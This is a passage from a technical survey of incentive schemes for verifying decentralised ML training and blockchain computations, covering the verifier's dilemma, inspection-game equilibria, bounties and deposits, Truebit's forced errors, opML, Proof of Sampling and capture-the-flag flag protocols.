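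In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues calculate what a verifier would earn under their basic protocol. Five verifiers must each check 50 stages. A simple majority vote determines their pay, and the average pay is twice the cost of checking an honest run. Four verifiers are honest, and the question is how many stages the fifth should check. The share of honest runs varies from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20 percentage points, and dishonest provers train 90 per cent of their stages properly.

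When every run was honest, the fifth verifier earned the most by accepting them all without checking. When a substantial share of runs were dishonest, 20 to 30 checks were enough to catch most of the cheats, so the remaining 20 to 30 were not worth their cost. The lowest nonzero cheating rate in the calculation is 20 per cent, far higher than anyone would want in a working scheme, and at lower rates the verifier has less reason to keep checking. These figures come from a model of a verifier who maximises income, so they don't show how people would actually behave.

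A verifier who skips some checks may not make cheating profitable right away, since a few reliable checks can deter a prover who wants only the reward. But the verifier now decides how many checks take place, and does fewer as cheating becomes rarer. This also misleads anyone relying on the full sample to catch a prover with other motives. If a tenth of a run's stages are faked, 50 checks will miss all of them about one time in 200, and seven checks will miss them nearly half the time.

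### Premises that could be dropped

The theorem needs every one of its conditions, so a scheme can avoid its conclusion by changing any of them.

When reports contain only "success" or "fail", a verifier who says "success" without checking an honest run submits the same report as one who checked it. To distinguish the two, the verifier could also be required to report something that only the computation reveals. Zhao and colleagues do this by planting flags for the verifier to identify. The extra information must be hard to guess or copy, or a lazy verifier could supply it without checking.

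The version of the theorem in *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) explicitly assumes that an honest run always passes. If honest runs sometimes failed, a verifier who always reported "success" without checking would sometimes give a different report from one who had checked. The paper mentions that this uncertainty can arise naturally when verifiers check a trained model's output, and can then serve the same purpose as a planted answer.

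Paying verifiers for agreement encourages them to check only if different verifiers see the same irregularity. Suppose each verifier gets a false "fail" one time in 100, independently of the others. One verifier's "fail" then doesn't help predict what the others will report, so the scheme still rewards a verifier who always reports "success". If the irregularity is in the run itself, every verifier who checks finds it, and the report of a verifier who didn't check differs from theirs. But an honest prover may lose the reward unless the payment rule distinguishes such an irregularity from cheating.

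*Checking has a cost.* Landis first considers a version of the rollup game in which looking for errors is free. This version has a pure equilibrium in which the operator is honest and the challenger always looks but finds nothing to challenge. For training, the closest thing to free checking is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that lets others confirm a result without repeating the computation. But producing the proof shifts the expense to the prover. Zhao and colleagues put the overhead of such proofs at 1,000 times the original computation or more, compared with a tenth or less for their own scheme.

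The theorem holds for any cost above zero, but it assumes that verifiers care only about money. When checking is cheap, other motives may be enough to make them check. Landis points out that frequent users of a rollup may run a checking node to protect their own transactions or to get useful data.

*Nobody can see whether the verifier did the work.* This condition is implicit in the payment rule, which depends on the reports and the prover's conduct but not on the verifier's conduct. An employer who could watch an inspector re-run the stages could pay for the work itself, but this is harder among strangers. The developers of Arbitrum, the largest optimistic rollup when Landis was writing, have considered paying checkers directly. Landis objects that somebody would then have to confirm that the checkers had searched properly, and that person would need an incentive too.

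A program that checks at random could replace the paid verifier. Landis calculates that the program deters a dishonest operator if it checks with a probability above z/(z + d), where z is what the operator could steal and d is the deposit. If z is 24 times d, the program has to check more than 96 per cent of the time, which is almost as much work as checking every time. Provers who want only the reward gain much less from faking a stage, so far fewer checks would deter them. But a program on the blockchain would have to re-run the training itself, and computation there is expensive.

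The theorem covers only equilibria in which each party settles on one definite choice. It does not rule out mixed equilibria, in which parties choose at random among their options. Schemes built on bounties and deposits reach equilibria of this kind, but cheating continues at a steady rate.

### Evidence from running blockchains

Alharby and colleagues measured how much a miner could gain by not verifying blocks on Ethereum as it was in 2020. They collected about 324,000 smart-contract transactions, timed them on a desktop computer, and fed the results into a simulation of the network. Checking a block took 0.23 seconds on average, and a new block arrived about every 12 seconds. Skipping the check raised a miner's income by less than 2 per cent.

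At 16 times the computation then allowed in a block, a check took 3.2 seconds, and a miner with a tenth of the network's computing power could earn about 22 per cent more by skipping it. Small miners gained more than large ones because they had more blocks from other people to check.

The gain also depended on how often blocks were invalid. In one simulation, a special node deliberately produced invalid blocks, about 4 per cent of the total. At the 2020 block size, the miner with a tenth of the computing power lost about 5 per cent by not verifying. With the larger blocks, skipping verification was still profitable, but the gain fell from 22 to 13.6 per cent. This fits the logic of Theorem 5.3, since checking is worth more when there are more faults to find. Alharby and colleagues regard their figures as a worst case because the simulation assumed full blocks that contained only smart-contract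 transactions, which are slow to check.

*It Takes Two* cites this study and a 2022 study by Smuseva and others as evidence that participants in Ethereum often have an incentive not to verify. In *Verifier's Dilemma in Proof-of-Work Public Blockchains* (2025), Smuseva, Marin and colleagues derived formulas for when this incentive exists. They also calculated how many invalid blocks a network should inject to make skipping verification unprofitable while slowing the network as little as possible.

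None of these studies counted miners who actually skipped verification. *It Takes Two* suggests that miners may verify honestly even where it is slightly irrational, because invalid blocks in the original Bitcoin and Ethereum designs are easy to detect. This is less reassuring for training runs, because checking 50 stages took 171 seconds on a graphics card in one of Zhao and colleagues' small experiments, and re-running parts of a large model's training would take far longer.

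Ethereum has since replaced mining with proof-of-stake, in which participants called validators put down deposits and vote on new blocks. Homoliak, Hruby and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Verifier's Dilemma and Staking Pools Adversely Affect Decentralization of Ethereum* that validators still have an incentive to skip checking. The protocol cannot detect whether a validator checked a block before voting for it, and a validator who takes time to check may vote late and lose part of the reward. Homoliak and colleagues estimate that running costs take about 20 per cent of the rewards for a validator who checks and about 4 per cent for one who doesn't. For equal rewards, a validator who skips checking therefore keeps about 96 cents of every dollar instead of 80, which is a fifth more.

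In the simulations, the lazy strategy consistently earned more than the honest one. When validators could also share costs by joining a pool, a version of the lazy strategy spread until the whole population had merged into a single pool. The simulations assume that validators move towards whatever earns most, but real validators may do so slowly or not at all.

A lazy verifier may also copy someone else's answer. *Under the space threat* (Malakhov, Marin and colleagues, 2024) describes this danger in Cosmos, another proof-of-stake blockchain, where a few validators hold much of the voting power and the others can save effort by voting as the largest ones do. The paper models how failed votes slow the network, but it does not measure how common copying is.

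Landis wrote in 2023 that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem for optimistic rollups. Their operators had not yet let outsiders process transactions, so the checkers did not have to guard against strangers.

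## Bounties and deposits, and the cheating they leave in place

The simplest way to motivate a verifier is to pay it a bounty for each cheat it finds, usually out of a deposit that the cheating prover forfeits. Because of the verifier's dilemma, this scheme reaches a mixed equilibrium at best, and the payments determine how much cheating remains.

### Solving the inspection game

Suppose a run costs M = $1,000 to train, the reward is R = $2,000, and the prover has put down a deposit of D = $2,000. The prover either trains honestly or fakes the whole run. The verifier either re-runs one stage for $1 or reports "success" without looking. A check always exposes a fake, which earns the verifier $100 on top of its ordinary fee. Each cell gives the prover's profit first, then the verifier's gain or loss relative to that fee.

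| | Verifier checks | Verifier doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Prover trains | 1,000, −1 | 1,000, 0 |
| Prover fakes | −2,000, 99 | 2,000, 0 |

As with the ticket inspector, one side would always rather switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed. To find it, let q be the probability that the verifier checks and κ the chance that a check exposes a fake. An honest prover earns R − M. A prover who fakes the run earns R − κq(R + D) on average, since being caught means losing both the reward and the deposit. The two are equal when

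q = M / (κ(R + D))

In the example, q is 1,000/4,000, or one quarter. If a check exposed a fake only half the time, the verifier would have to check half the runs.

The verifier breaks even at the cheating rate already derived for bounties. With c for the cost of a check, b for the bounty in excess of the fee and ε for the share of provers who cheat, that rate is

ε = c / (κb)

Here, the share of provers who cheat settles at 1 in 100. Above that rate, verifiers would check every run and cheating would lose money, and below it they would stop checking and cheating would become profitable.

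The prover's payoffs therefore determine how often the verifier checks, and the verifier's payoffs determine how often provers cheat. The next table shows the effect of changing one payment at a time.

| | Runs faked | Runs checked | Fakes that pass, per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 25% | 75 |
| Bounty of $1,000 | 0.1% | 25% | 7.5 |
| Deposit of $18,000 | 1% | 5% | 95 |
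| Checks cost $2 | 2% | 25% | 150 |

Making the bounty ten times as large cuts the cheating rate to a tenth, but no bounty brings it to zero. A larger deposit leaves the cheating rate unchanged and lets more fakes through, because fewer checks are enough to offset the prover's gain from cheating.

Partial cheating fits the same equilibrium. When the verifier re-runs one stage in a quarter of all runs, a prover who fakes a tenth of the stages saves a tenth of the cost and runs a tenth of the risk of being caught, so it earns the same $1,000 on average. Checking then breaks even only if one prover in ten cheats, so 1 per cent of all stages are fake whether provers fake whole runs or a tenth of each.

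### When the bounty comes out of the deposit

In the example, the bounty and the deposit can change independently. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, instead study a game in which the checker who exposes a false claim receives the claimant's whole deposit as the bounty. Raising the deposit then reduces both false claims and checking. The larger bounty would encourage checking if false claims stayed as frequent, but they become rarer.

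In the paper's numerical example, a false claim that nobody challenges lets the claimant steal $1 billion. Checking costs $1, the claimant's deposit is $1 million, and a checker who misses a successful theft loses $100,000. With one checker, about one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the checker examines 99.9 per cent of claims.

Adding checkers makes false claims more common. With 12 checkers, each examines only 44 per cent of claims, but the chance that at least one examines a given claim is still 99.9 per cent, because that is the level at which the claimant is indifferent between cheating and being honest. Since the checkers share any prize, they need more false claims to make their work worthwhile, and the rate of false claims rises to about one in 290,000. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few checkers as possible, with some spare in case one goes offline.

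Paying the whole deposit to the challenger also lets a dishonest claimant avoid any loss by challenging itself from a second account, as *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) points out. An honest challenger who arrives later may then get nothing. Networks can limit this by destroying part of the deposit, but that leaves a smaller bounty for honest challengers. The paper also proves that fair and effective incentives are generally easier to design if several challengers can win rather than only one.

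Verifiers can abuse bounties too, by challenging without checking. *Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2025) analyses a game that rewards validators for a successful challenge and pays them nothing when the announcement is valid. The proof in the paper's 2024 version lets validators check honestly, free-ride or act as a "chance-taker", and again shows that there is no pure equilibrium. Landis also adds blind challenges to the rollup game and finds further mixed equilibria.

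In the training example, a blind challenge would win $100 one time in 100, for an average gain of $1 with no computation. Requiring challengers to deposit slightly more than $1, which they lose if the challenge fails, would remove this gain. Real deposits would also have to cover the cost of settling a groundless dispute.

### opML and its equilibrium

In *opML*, Conway, So and colleagues (2024) apply the challenge system of optimistic rollups to machine learning. They mainly consider inference (running a trained model to get an answer), though they say the design can also support training. A submitter runs the model and posts the result. If a validator disputes it before a deadline, the two parties repeatedly halve the computation until they find a single instruction they disagree on. The blockchain then executes that instruction to decide who is right. A dispute over a million instructions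 takes about 20 rounds.

This approach is appealing because the blockchain repeats none of the computation unless someone disputes a result. Conway and colleagues could run a language model with 7 billion parameters on an ordinary PC without a graphics card.

One honest validator is enough to defeat a false result. If ten validators are each malicious with probability one half, independently of one another, at least one is honest 99.9 per cent of the time. But "honest" in this calculation means that the validator always checks, and a validator who is merely out for money has no reason to. Conway and colleagues solve this game as well and find a mixed equilibrium:

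cheating rate = cost of checking / (reward for a successful challenge + validator's loss if a false result stands)

checking rate = (gain from cheating + cost of the computation) / (gain from cheating + submitter's stake)

The second formula follows from their proof, but their printed theorem has a different denominator. They consider this equilibrium unsatisfactory and add an "attention challenge" to avoid it.

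The submitter first publishes only a hash of its address and the result. Each validator hashes its own address together with the result it has computed, and must respond if the hash falls below a set threshold. A validator who hasn't computed the result can't tell whether it has to respond, and pays a penalty if it fails to respond when required. If the penalty times the chance of having to respond exceeds the cost of the computation, a validator is better off checking even when nobody cheats.

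Zhao and colleagues classify opML as a mixed-equilibrium scheme whose penalty stops working when cheating is very rare. That is true of the basic game, but the penalty for silence does not depend on how many submitters cheat.

The attention challenge has a different weakness. If every submitter is honest, a validator who checks everything pays for the computation each time and earns nothing, so it would do better not to sign up. Conway and colleagues estimate the extra cost at $0.002 per request, but this covers only the locked-up deposit and the fee for responding, not the validator's computation. Mamageishvili and Felten propose a similar system in which validators must occasionally answer, but the reward for a correct answer is large enough to pay for earlier checks as well. In either system, a validator could also avoid the computation by getting the answer from another validator.

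### Proof of Sampling and compulsory checks

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) avoids the mixed equilibrium by having the protocol, rather than the verifier, decide when to check. A randomly chosen server, the asserter, performs a task. With a fixed probability p, the protocol then assigns the same task to one or more other servers, the validators. Each validator computes the result without seeing the asserter's answer and reports the result itself, not "success" or "fail". If all the answers match, everyone gets paid, so validators don't need to find fraud to earn their fee. If the answers differ, an arbitration process identifies the dishonest servers, which lose their deposits.

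For the version with one validator, honesty is the only equilibrium, according to Zhang and Wang, if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

where C is the cost of the task, R the reward, S the deposit and r the share of the network that the asserter controls. With R and S both equal to 2C and no collusion, p must exceed 1/4. This is the checking rate from the inspection game, but here the protocol can commit to a rate slightly above it, whereas a verifier free to choose would stop checking once cheating stopped.

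Zhang and Wang's comparison of opML and Proof of Sampling shows how much this commitment matters. They assume a reward of 1.2C and a deposit of 150C. Under opML, with a net bounty of 100C, they calculate that 0.98 per cent of results would be undetected frauds, or about one every two days for someone who makes 50 requests a day. In that equilibrium, validators check only about 0.66 per cent of results, so almost every fraud succeeds. Under Proof of Sampling, compulsory checks on just over 0.735 per cent of tasks would deter all fraud, even if the asserter controlled a tenth of the network.

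Zhao and colleagues nevertheless list Proof of Sampling among the schemes with mixed equilibria and a few cheaters. This doesn't fit the protocol that Zhang and Wang describe. Its validators must report an answer they can only get by doing the work, so the theorem about pass/fail reports doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues' other objection, that rare checks require high deposits and catch few cheats, is stronger. In the example, a server that cheats anyway goes uncaught more than 99 times in 100. For a $1,000 training run, a deposit of 150 times the cost would be $150,000.

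The claim that honesty is the only equilibrium also assumes that two servers' answers never match unless both are honest or they collude. Zhang and Wang themselves worry about servers that secretly run a smaller model than the customer ordered. If two servers independently chose the same smaller model, with the same seed and the reproducible arithmetic that the protocol requires, their answers would match. A validator who expected this would earn the same reward for running the smaller model as for exposing the fraud, and would do less computation.

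The method is also hard to apply to a stage-by-stage check of a training run. Validators in Proof of Sampling must produce an answer they haven't seen, but the prover in the basic protocol has already published the hash of every checkpoint, so a lazy verifier could copy the hashes. To prevent this, the prover would have to commit to the checkpoints without revealing the individual hashes until the verifier had answered. Re-running whole tasks would avoid the problem, but re-running a quarter of all $1,000 runs would add an average of $250 to the cost of every run.

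Hyperbolic, the company where Zhang and Wang developed the protocol, describes a version that samples new servers at a higher rate than those with a good record. The checks run on "trusted validator nodes", so the scheme depends less on the incentives of anonymous validators.

### Who pays for checks that find nothing

Designers of schemes that rely on voluntary challengers often compare the reward for a successful challenge with its cost. In *TAO* (2025), a system for verifying neural-network computations, a successful challenger receives a share of the cheater's deposit that exceeds the cost of the challenge. This makes it worthwhile to challenge a known fraud. But if one result in 100 is fraudulent, a challenger has to check about 100 results to find it, and the reward must cover the cost of all those checks.

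Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol for checking arbitrary tasks, in which anyone can challenge a result and anyone can challenge the ruling on that challenge. They argue that truthful work is the equilibrium whenever

B > F / P

where B is the deposit at risk, F the cost of exposing an error and P a probability. They define P as the estimated chance that an error exists, and in that sense the condition is the verifier's break-even point from the inspection game. The deposit it requires therefore grows without limit as errors become rarer.

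When they turn to the person doing the task, Shi and Joo use the same symbol for the chance that somebody challenges a wrong result. That chance has to stay high to deter cheating, but the probability the symbol first stood for falls as cheating becomes rarer. By treating the two as one number, Shi and Joo assume the checking they are trying to explain. The same confusion affects their prediction that better AI will strengthen the protocol by making errors cheaper to detect and more likely to be detected. Cheaper checks do help, but if better AI also makes fewer errors, each check is less likely to earn a reward.

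Shi and Joo acknowledge part of the problem and suggest "subsidized challengers" for cases where challengers consider errors very unlikely. Somebody would fund these challengers to investigate whether or not they expected a profit. Shi and Joo don't say where the money would come from, or how the funder would know that the challengers had done the work. *EigenAI* (2026) suggests that user fees in its own inference network could fund small rewards for randomly selected nodes that repeat some of the computations. These routine audits have no power to take anyone's deposit. They are meant to keep some chance of inspection when nobody has raised a dispute.

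Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better than their equilibrium, because some validators are also motivated by altruism or concern for their reputation. When a check costs $1 and the bounty is $1 million, as in their example, the remaining cheating is so rare that a simple bounty may well be enough. A simple bounty is less likely to be enough for training runs, because checks can be expensive compared with any deposit a prover could afford.

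### Disputes over training runs

The expense is clearest when the challenger has to repeat the entire run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, an auditor who challenges a trainer trains the model again and stores the weights in a tree of hashes. A binary search then finds the steps where the two runs differ. If a bounty had to pay for this, auditing a $1,000 run for a $2,000 bounty would be worthwhile only if at least half of all runs were dishonest. Reducing the cheating rate to 1 in 100 would require a $100,000 bounty.

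*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system developed mainly at the company Gensyn, has several trainers each do the whole job from the start. If their outputs agree, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee with little computing power compares the trainers' checkpoint hashes to find the first interval in which they diverge. The trainers re-run that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and the process repeats until it isolates a single training step. The referee then finds the first operation in that step on which the trainers disagree, such as a matrix multiplication, and if necessary repeats only that operation.

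With 20 checkpoints at each level, each trainer repeats less than 6 per cent of the run to settle a dispute. Using a second trainer adds much more computation, doubling the total even when everyone is honest. In return, the client gets the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest.

In Verde, the party who raises a dispute has already done the training as part of the job, so the system doesn't depend on a volunteer to look for fraud. But it does assume that at least one trainer did the training honestly. If all the trainers take the same shortcut and return the same output, no dispute begins. If they all cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining false result. Arun and colleagues say that a working system would need trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre. It would also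 need payments for both the training and the disputes, which they leave to future work.

Su and colleagues replace the volunteer with a paid committee that checks a random sample of training intervals. The committee's fee must at least cover its costs. They take these arrangements from existing blockchain systems and say that incentive design is not their main contribution. The fee doesn't by itself give members a reason to check, so the scheme depends on its assumption that most of them are honest.

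## Planting known answers for the verifier to find

A bounty for finding cheating stops motivating verifiers once cheating becomes rare. Several schemes therefore give verifiers something to find even when nobody has cheated. These schemes need someone to plant the finds without revealing their locations to the verifiers, and someone to pay for them.

### Forced errors in Truebit

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes the design of Truebit, a market in which Ethereum users pay strangers to run computations too large for the blockchain itself. Truebit offers a bounty for finding errors. To make sure there are errors to find, it requires the solver (the party that runs the computation) to submit a wrong answer, called a forced error, in about one task in 1,000.

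1. Before taking on a task, the solver publishes the hash of a secret random string.
2. After running the computation, the solver publishes the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong.
3. The network adds its next block. The hash of this block, combined with the secret string, determines whether an error is forced. Only the solver can work this out.
4. The solver submits the wrong answer if an error is forced, and the right one otherwise.
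5. Verifiers have until a deadline to challenge the answer. The solver then reveals the secret string. If the error was forced, the challengers win a jackpot and the customer receives the right answer.

The solver cannot pick out tasks with forced errors, because it commits to its answers before it learns about the error. Verifiers can challenge the second answer too. Otherwise a solver could submit the right answer when it should have submitted the wrong one, and claim the jackpot while everyone else stayed silent.

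Verifiers in Truebit still report only whether an answer is right. But the theorem about pass/fail reports doesn't apply, because an honest solver's answer sometimes fails the check.

Customers pay for the jackpots through a tax on every task. Only one task in 1,000 has a forced error, and verifiers earn nothing on the others, so the jackpot has to be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check. If verifiers had to repeat a $1,000 training run in full to check it, the jackpot would have to be at least $1 million. No payout may exceed a third of the fund, so the fund would have to hold at least $3 million. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate the tax at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

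The payout also halves with each additional challenger. Koch and Reitwießner (2018) explain in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* that this defends against people who take part under several names. However, it also lets an attacker reduce the jackpot to almost nothing by challenging one forced error a hundred times. Discouraged verifiers may then ignore a false result that the attacker submits later. Teutsch and Reitwießner respond that verifiers should choose tasks at random. If the tax pays for six verifiers per task and the attacker controls at most a sixth of them, the others will catch a false result more than 99 per cent of the time.

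Mamageishvili and Felten mention that the designer of a rollup protocol could similarly post false claims to keep the checker working. With a single checker and the figures in their example, slightly more than one false claim in 1.1 million would be enough. The designer would lose a $1 million deposit for each false claim, or about 91 cents per claim averaged over all claims.

### Attention challenges

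The system that Mamageishvili and Felten work out in detail needs no false claims. Like opML's attention challenge, it requires validators to respond to only some claims, and they can't tell which ones without doing the computation.

The asserter, who claims that a computation on input x gives the result f(x), first publishes x and a number derived from a secret. Each validator combines this number with its own private key to obtain a second secret, which only it and the asserter can compute. The validator hashes the second secret together with f(x), and the hash determines whether the validator must post a short response. Since each validator has a different second secret, validators can't tell from one another's responses whether they have to respond.

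The asserter reveals f(x) only after the response deadline. If a validator responded wrongly or wrongly stayed silent, the asserter can then prove it by revealing its own secret, and the validator loses its deposit. Half of the deposit goes to the asserter, which gives it a reason to look for such failures, and the protocol destroys the rest.

The protocol pays validators for correct responses. Suppose a check costs $1, a validator has to respond to one claim in 1,000, and its deposit is $100,000. A validator that skips a check saves $1 but loses an average of $100. This is enough to make validators check, but they will sign up only if their pay also covers their costs. Each response must therefore earn a validator at least $1,000, plus the cost of posting the response and the interest it gives up on its deposit. On average, the protocol pays each validator slightly more than $1 per claim,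 whether or not anyone cheats.

*Looking for Attention* (2025) builds on this work with a randomised attention test for monitoring rollup validators.

### Why planting false training runs works badly

A forced error in Truebit takes almost no work to produce. The solver publishes only a hash of the wrong answer, which can be any random string, and a verifier has to repeat the whole computation to detect the error. A verifier of a training run, however, sees a chain of separate stages and re-runs only a sample of them.

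Zhao and colleagues explain why this makes planted runs difficult to design. If most of a planted run is false, one check exposes it and the remaining checks are pointless. If most of it is honest, somebody has to pay for almost a full training run that produces a useless model.

The table shows the trade-off for a run of 1,000 stages that cost $1 each. It assumes that nobody actually cheats, that planted runs are rare, and that the bounty is just large enough to make 50 checks worthwhile. The last column spreads the bounties over all runs, so it doesn't depend on how often the scheme plants a run.

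| False stages in a planted run | Cost of producing it | Average bounty per verifier, over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $999 | $50 |
| 10 | $990 | $63 |
| 100 | $900 | about $1,900 |
| 1,000 | $0 | no bounty is large enough |

The bounties in the first two rows are reasonable compared with the $50 that fifty checks cost the verifier. With 100 false stages, the first 49 checks catch nearly every planted run. Only about one planted run in 1,900 gets past them and is caught by the fiftieth check, so the bounty must be very large to make that check worthwhile.

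Planting runs less often reduces the cost of producing them but requires a larger bounty. If one run in 100 is planted and has ten false stages, the planted runs add about $10 to the average cost of a run, and the bounty has to be nearly $16,000. These sums are not prohibitive, but the scheme would also need a way to assign provers to produce useless runs and pay them for it. Real cheats may fake any share of their stages, so it is hard to choose what share to fake in the planted runs or to predict how verifiers will respond to a mix of planted runs and real cheating.

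Putting one invalid stage into an ordinary run would be cheaper, but the prover would train every later stage from a bad checkpoint, and the customer could end up with a damaged model.

### Flags that leave the model valid

Zhao and colleagues' solution is the capture-the-flag protocol, which plants valid stages, called flags, in ordinary runs. The prover trains the flags honestly but with an alternative seed, so the batches differ. The prover still uses all the data and does the same amount of work, and the resulting checkpoint is a legitimate starting point for the next stage.

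Each stage has a normal seed and two alternatives, all derived from the run's seed. A stage trained with the first alternative is an F₁ flag, and one trained with the second is an F₂ flag.

1. The prover secretly shuffles the numbers from 1 to T and assigns one to each stage. Stages with numbers up to η × T are flags, F₁ if the number is odd and F₂ if it is even. With 1,000 stages and η = 0.2, this gives 100 flags of each kind.
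2. The prover trains the stages in order with the seeds that the list requires. It then publishes the hashes of all the checkpoints and a hash of the list.
3. Several verifiers sign up. Each broadcasts a random number, and the numbers together determine which α stages they will all check.
4. The prover hands over the weights before and after each of these stages.
5. Each verifier compares the files with the published hashes and reports "invalid" if they don't match. Otherwise it re-runs the stage with the normal seed, and reports "normal" if the result matches the prover's.
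6. If the result doesn't match, the verifier picks one of the two alternative seeds at random and runs the stage again. If this run matches, it reports that kind of flag. If not, it reports the other kind without trying it.
7. Each verifier publishes a hash of its reports. Once all the hashes are in, the verifiers reveal their reports and the prover reveals its list. Verifiers earn a reward, R1, for every flag they have identified correctly.

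Steps 3 and 7 need changes. In step 3, the last verifier to broadcast a number can see all the others and try out different values for its own. If a tenth of the stages are fake, a random sample of 50 misses them all about one time in 200, so a last verifier working with the prover could find a sample with no fake stages within a few hundred attempts. This would be much harder if the verifiers first published hashes of their numbers. In step 7, honest verifiers of an honest run all have the same reports, so they publish the same hash. A lazy verifier could copy the hash, wait for someone else to reveal their reports, and repeat them. Each hash should therefore also cover the verifier's identity and a secret random number.

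### What the verifier sees at each kind of stage

Suppose again that running a stage costs $1. The table shows what a verifier finds at four stages. At the last one, the prover did no training and saved the previous checkpoint again.

| What the prover did | What the verifier finds | Report | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the normal seed | The normal seed matches | Normal | $1 |
| Used the F₁ seed | The normal seed fails; then F₁ matches or F₂ fails | F₁ | $2 |
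| Used the F₂ seed | The normal seed fails; then F₂ matches or F₁ fails | F₂ | $2 |
| Skipped the training | The normal seed fails; then the chosen alternative fails | The kind it didn't try | $2 |

The verifier identifies a real flag correctly whichever alternative it tries. At the skipped stage, its report depends only on which alternative it happened to try. The report always contradicts the prover's list if the prover listed the stage as normal, but only half the time if the prover listed it as a flag of either kind, which is why the earlier calculations use a detection probability of 1/2.

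A prover cannot disguise every stage in this way, because the list has room for only η × T flags. With η = 0.2, a prover who fakes all 1,000 stages has to list 800 of them as normal. A randomly chosen fake stage then passes a check 10 per cent of the time, so a completely faked run passes two checks by a single verifier about 1 per cent of the time. If the detection probability were 1/2 at every stage, it would pass both checks 25 per cent of the time.

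The timings in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Training took 2,782 seconds, or about 2.8 seconds per stage. Checking 50 stages of an honest run took 171 seconds, roughly the time needed to run 60 stages, which is consistent with a fifth of the sample needing a second run. When the prover had faked every stage, the check took 282 seconds, about the time needed to run each sampled stage twice.

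Checking an honest stage therefore takes 1 + η runs on average. One formula in the paper gives 1 + η/2, but this doesn't follow from the step before it.

### Why there are two kinds of flag

If there were only one kind of flag, a verifier would have no reason to run a stage again after the normal seed failed. It would just report "flag" and move on. A prover could then list its fake stages as flags, and the verifiers' reports would always match the list.

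With two kinds, a verifier who guesses after the first run is wrong half the time. The penalty for a wrong report is twice the reward for a correct one, so guessing loses money on average.

A third kind of flag would improve detection. If verifiers tried alternatives until only one was left, a disguised fake would match the prover's list one time in three instead of one time in two. But identifying a flag would take up to two extra runs instead of one.

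The verifier stops after its second run because a third would almost never change its report. Suppose 10 per cent of all stages are F₂ flags, and one prover in 100 cheats and fakes a tenth of its stages, so that 0.1 per cent of all stages are fake. If the normal seed and the F₁ seed have both failed, the stage is about 100 times as likely to be an F₂ flag as a fake. A third run would cost $1 and find a fake about once in 100 cases.

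This is the verifier's dilemma again on a smaller scale, and Zhao and colleagues accept it. Their verifier reports "invalid" only when the files don't match the published hashes. Any other kind of fake shows up as a disagreement between the verifiers' reports and the prover's list, so the protocol needs a rule for deciding who is at fault.

### How SEDULity uses flags

In Cao and colleagues' version, the prover draws the type of each stage independently. At a flag rate of 0.2, each stage has an 80 per cent chance of being normal and a 10 per cent chance of being each of the two kinds of flag. After training, the prover publishes a hash of the complete list of types.

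The number of flags therefore varies, usually between about 175 and 225 in a run of 1,000 stages, whereas the shuffled list in the original protocol fixes it exactly. This means a prover who lists some extra fakes as flags may not stand out. Cao and colleagues note that a prover who listed every stage as a flag would look suspicious, but they don't give a cut-off.

In SEDULity, each trained stage also gives the prover a small chance of adding a block to the blockchain. When a stage produces a block, everyone in the network has to re-run that stage, so the block reveals which seed the prover used. The verifiers leave these stages out of their samples because the flags are no longer secret.

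The requester, the customer who ordered the training, funds the flag reward by locking up the money in advance as part of the payment for the task. In Zhao and colleagues' version, "the system" pays the verifiers.

If a verifier's report contradicts the prover's list, other verifiers re-run the stage with the listed seed. They do the run that the first verifier had no incentive to do, but only at stages where the report and the list disagree.

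### Asking the verifier for a hidden result

A simpler test would give the verifier only the stage's starting weights, not its final ones. The verifier would run the stage with the normal seed and report a hash of the resulting weights. Guessing this hash is practically impossible, so a correct report would show that somebody had run the stage. The prover wouldn't need to plant flags, each check would take one run instead of 1.2, and a fake stage would always be exposed.

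Mamageishvili and Felten use this kind of blind recomputation in their attention challenges. They suggest that a rollup claim could contain only a hash that commits the asserter to f(x). The asserter would reveal f(x) when somebody challenged the claim or the network confirmed it. Proof of Sampling also uses blind recomputation, but of whole tasks.

It can't be used in the two training schemes because their provers publish checkpoint hashes, which a lazy verifier could copy. In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, the prover even hands over the finished weights of each sampled stage. Flags still work because neither the weights nor their hash shows which seed the prover used.

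The prover could prevent copying by hashing each checkpoint together with a secret random number. But each stage starts from the weights the previous stage ended with, so giving a verifier the starting weights for stage 401 would also reveal the answer for stage 400. A random sample of 50 stages from 1,000 contains about 2.5 neighbouring pairs on average. For each pair, the prover would have to wait for the answer to the earlier stage before releasing the starting weights for the later one. It would also have to withhold the finished model until the verifiers had answered for the last stage.

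Rounding differences would be harder to deal with. A verifier with the prover's weights can compare them with its own and ignore tiny differences caused by using different chips, but hashes match only if the weights are identical. Unless every machine produced identical results, verifiers would have to submit their full set of weights for each stage.

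## Settling disagreements between verifiers and the prover

Suppose a verifier reports that stage 401 is an F₁ flag, but the prover listed it as F₂. The prover may have skipped the stage and listed it as a flag to hide this, or the verifier may have guessed without running anything. Rerunning the stage once with the F₂ seed would settle the question. If the result matches the recorded weights, the verifier was wrong. Otherwise, the prover cheated.

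This run takes no more compute than any other stage, but someone has to do it, and everyone else has to believe the result. Appointing another verifier doesn't help if that verifier also has reason to guess. To avoid a separate round of arbitration, Zhao and colleagues have several verifiers check the same stages from the start and settle disagreements by vote.

### Five verifiers and a quorum of three

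Verifiers can join a task freely until its five places are full. All five check the same α stages and publish hashes of their reports before anyone reveals a report. The protocol then checks each stage for a quorum of at least three identical reports.

- If three or more verifiers agree with the prover's list, the protocol accepts the prover and those verifiers, and rejects the other verifiers.
- If three or more verifiers agree with one another but not with the list, the protocol accepts them and rejects the prover and the other verifiers.
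- If no three verifiers agree, the protocol rejects everyone.

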